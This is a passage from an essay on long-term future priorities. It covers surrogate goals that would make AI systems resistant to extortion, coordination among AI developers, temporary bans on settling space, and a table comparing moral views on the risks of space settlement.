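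Another proposal is to give a system a surrogate goal of protecting something harmless, in addition to its real goals. An extorter could then threaten the harmless thing instead of threatening to torture people, and carrying out the threat would do little damage. The system must respond equally to both kinds of threat, or the extorter will go back to the more effective one.

Coordination between AI developers would also help on most views. In a race, each developer has an incentive to neglect precautions against unlikely disasters, because these precautions don't make its system more useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk also recommends stronger security and internal checks to prevent malicious people from taking control of a powerful system.

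Several views also favour keeping options open. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He thinks it would plausibly have very low existential risk, room for many moral views and careful ways of making major decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests practical steps, including treaties that lapse unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on settling space or claiming resources there.

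Such a ban would sacrifice little even on the total view, since waiting a century would put only about one fifty-millionth of the reachable universe out of reach. The larger loss might come from extinction while we wait. If the ban added 0.1 points to the risk of extinction, then with s at 10 it would have to lower q by about 0.008 points to be worthwhile. It would also need enforcement, and an authority strong enough to keep everyone out of space might be hard to remove later.

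### Space settlement

Agreement on a temporary ban would leave open what should happen when it ends. Suppose humanity could either stay in the solar system and be certain of common-sense utopia, the small but wonderful future described earlier, or settle all 10²² reachable stars and get either a good future or a terrible one of equal size and intensity. For each of the value functions used earlier, the table shows the highest chance of the terrible future at which settlement is still worthwhile.

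| View | Value of staying | Highest acceptable chance of a terrible future |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻²² | About 50% |
| Linear, with suffering weighted 10 times | 10⁻²² | About 9% |
| Ceiling and floor, with bads mirroring goods | 0.63 | About 18% |
| Ceiling and no floor | 0.63 | About 1 in 3 × 10²² |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | 0 | None, unless settlers relieve suffering elsewhere |

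If the chance is 1%, people who hold the first three views should support settlement, and people who hold the last two should oppose it. More evidence about the risk would not necessarily make them agree, because on the last two views even a tiny chance is too high.

The two sides could still bargain over how settlement happens. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever claims it first might keep it indefinitely. Rules against cruelty would then have to be in place before the settlers leave. If such rules cut the chance of a terrible future from 1% to 0.1%, the value of settlement would rise from 0.89 to 0.989 for someone with an s of 10. A strict negative utilitarian would still prefer that nobody settle space, but if others were going to do so anyway, the rules would prevent nine-tenths of the suffering she expected.
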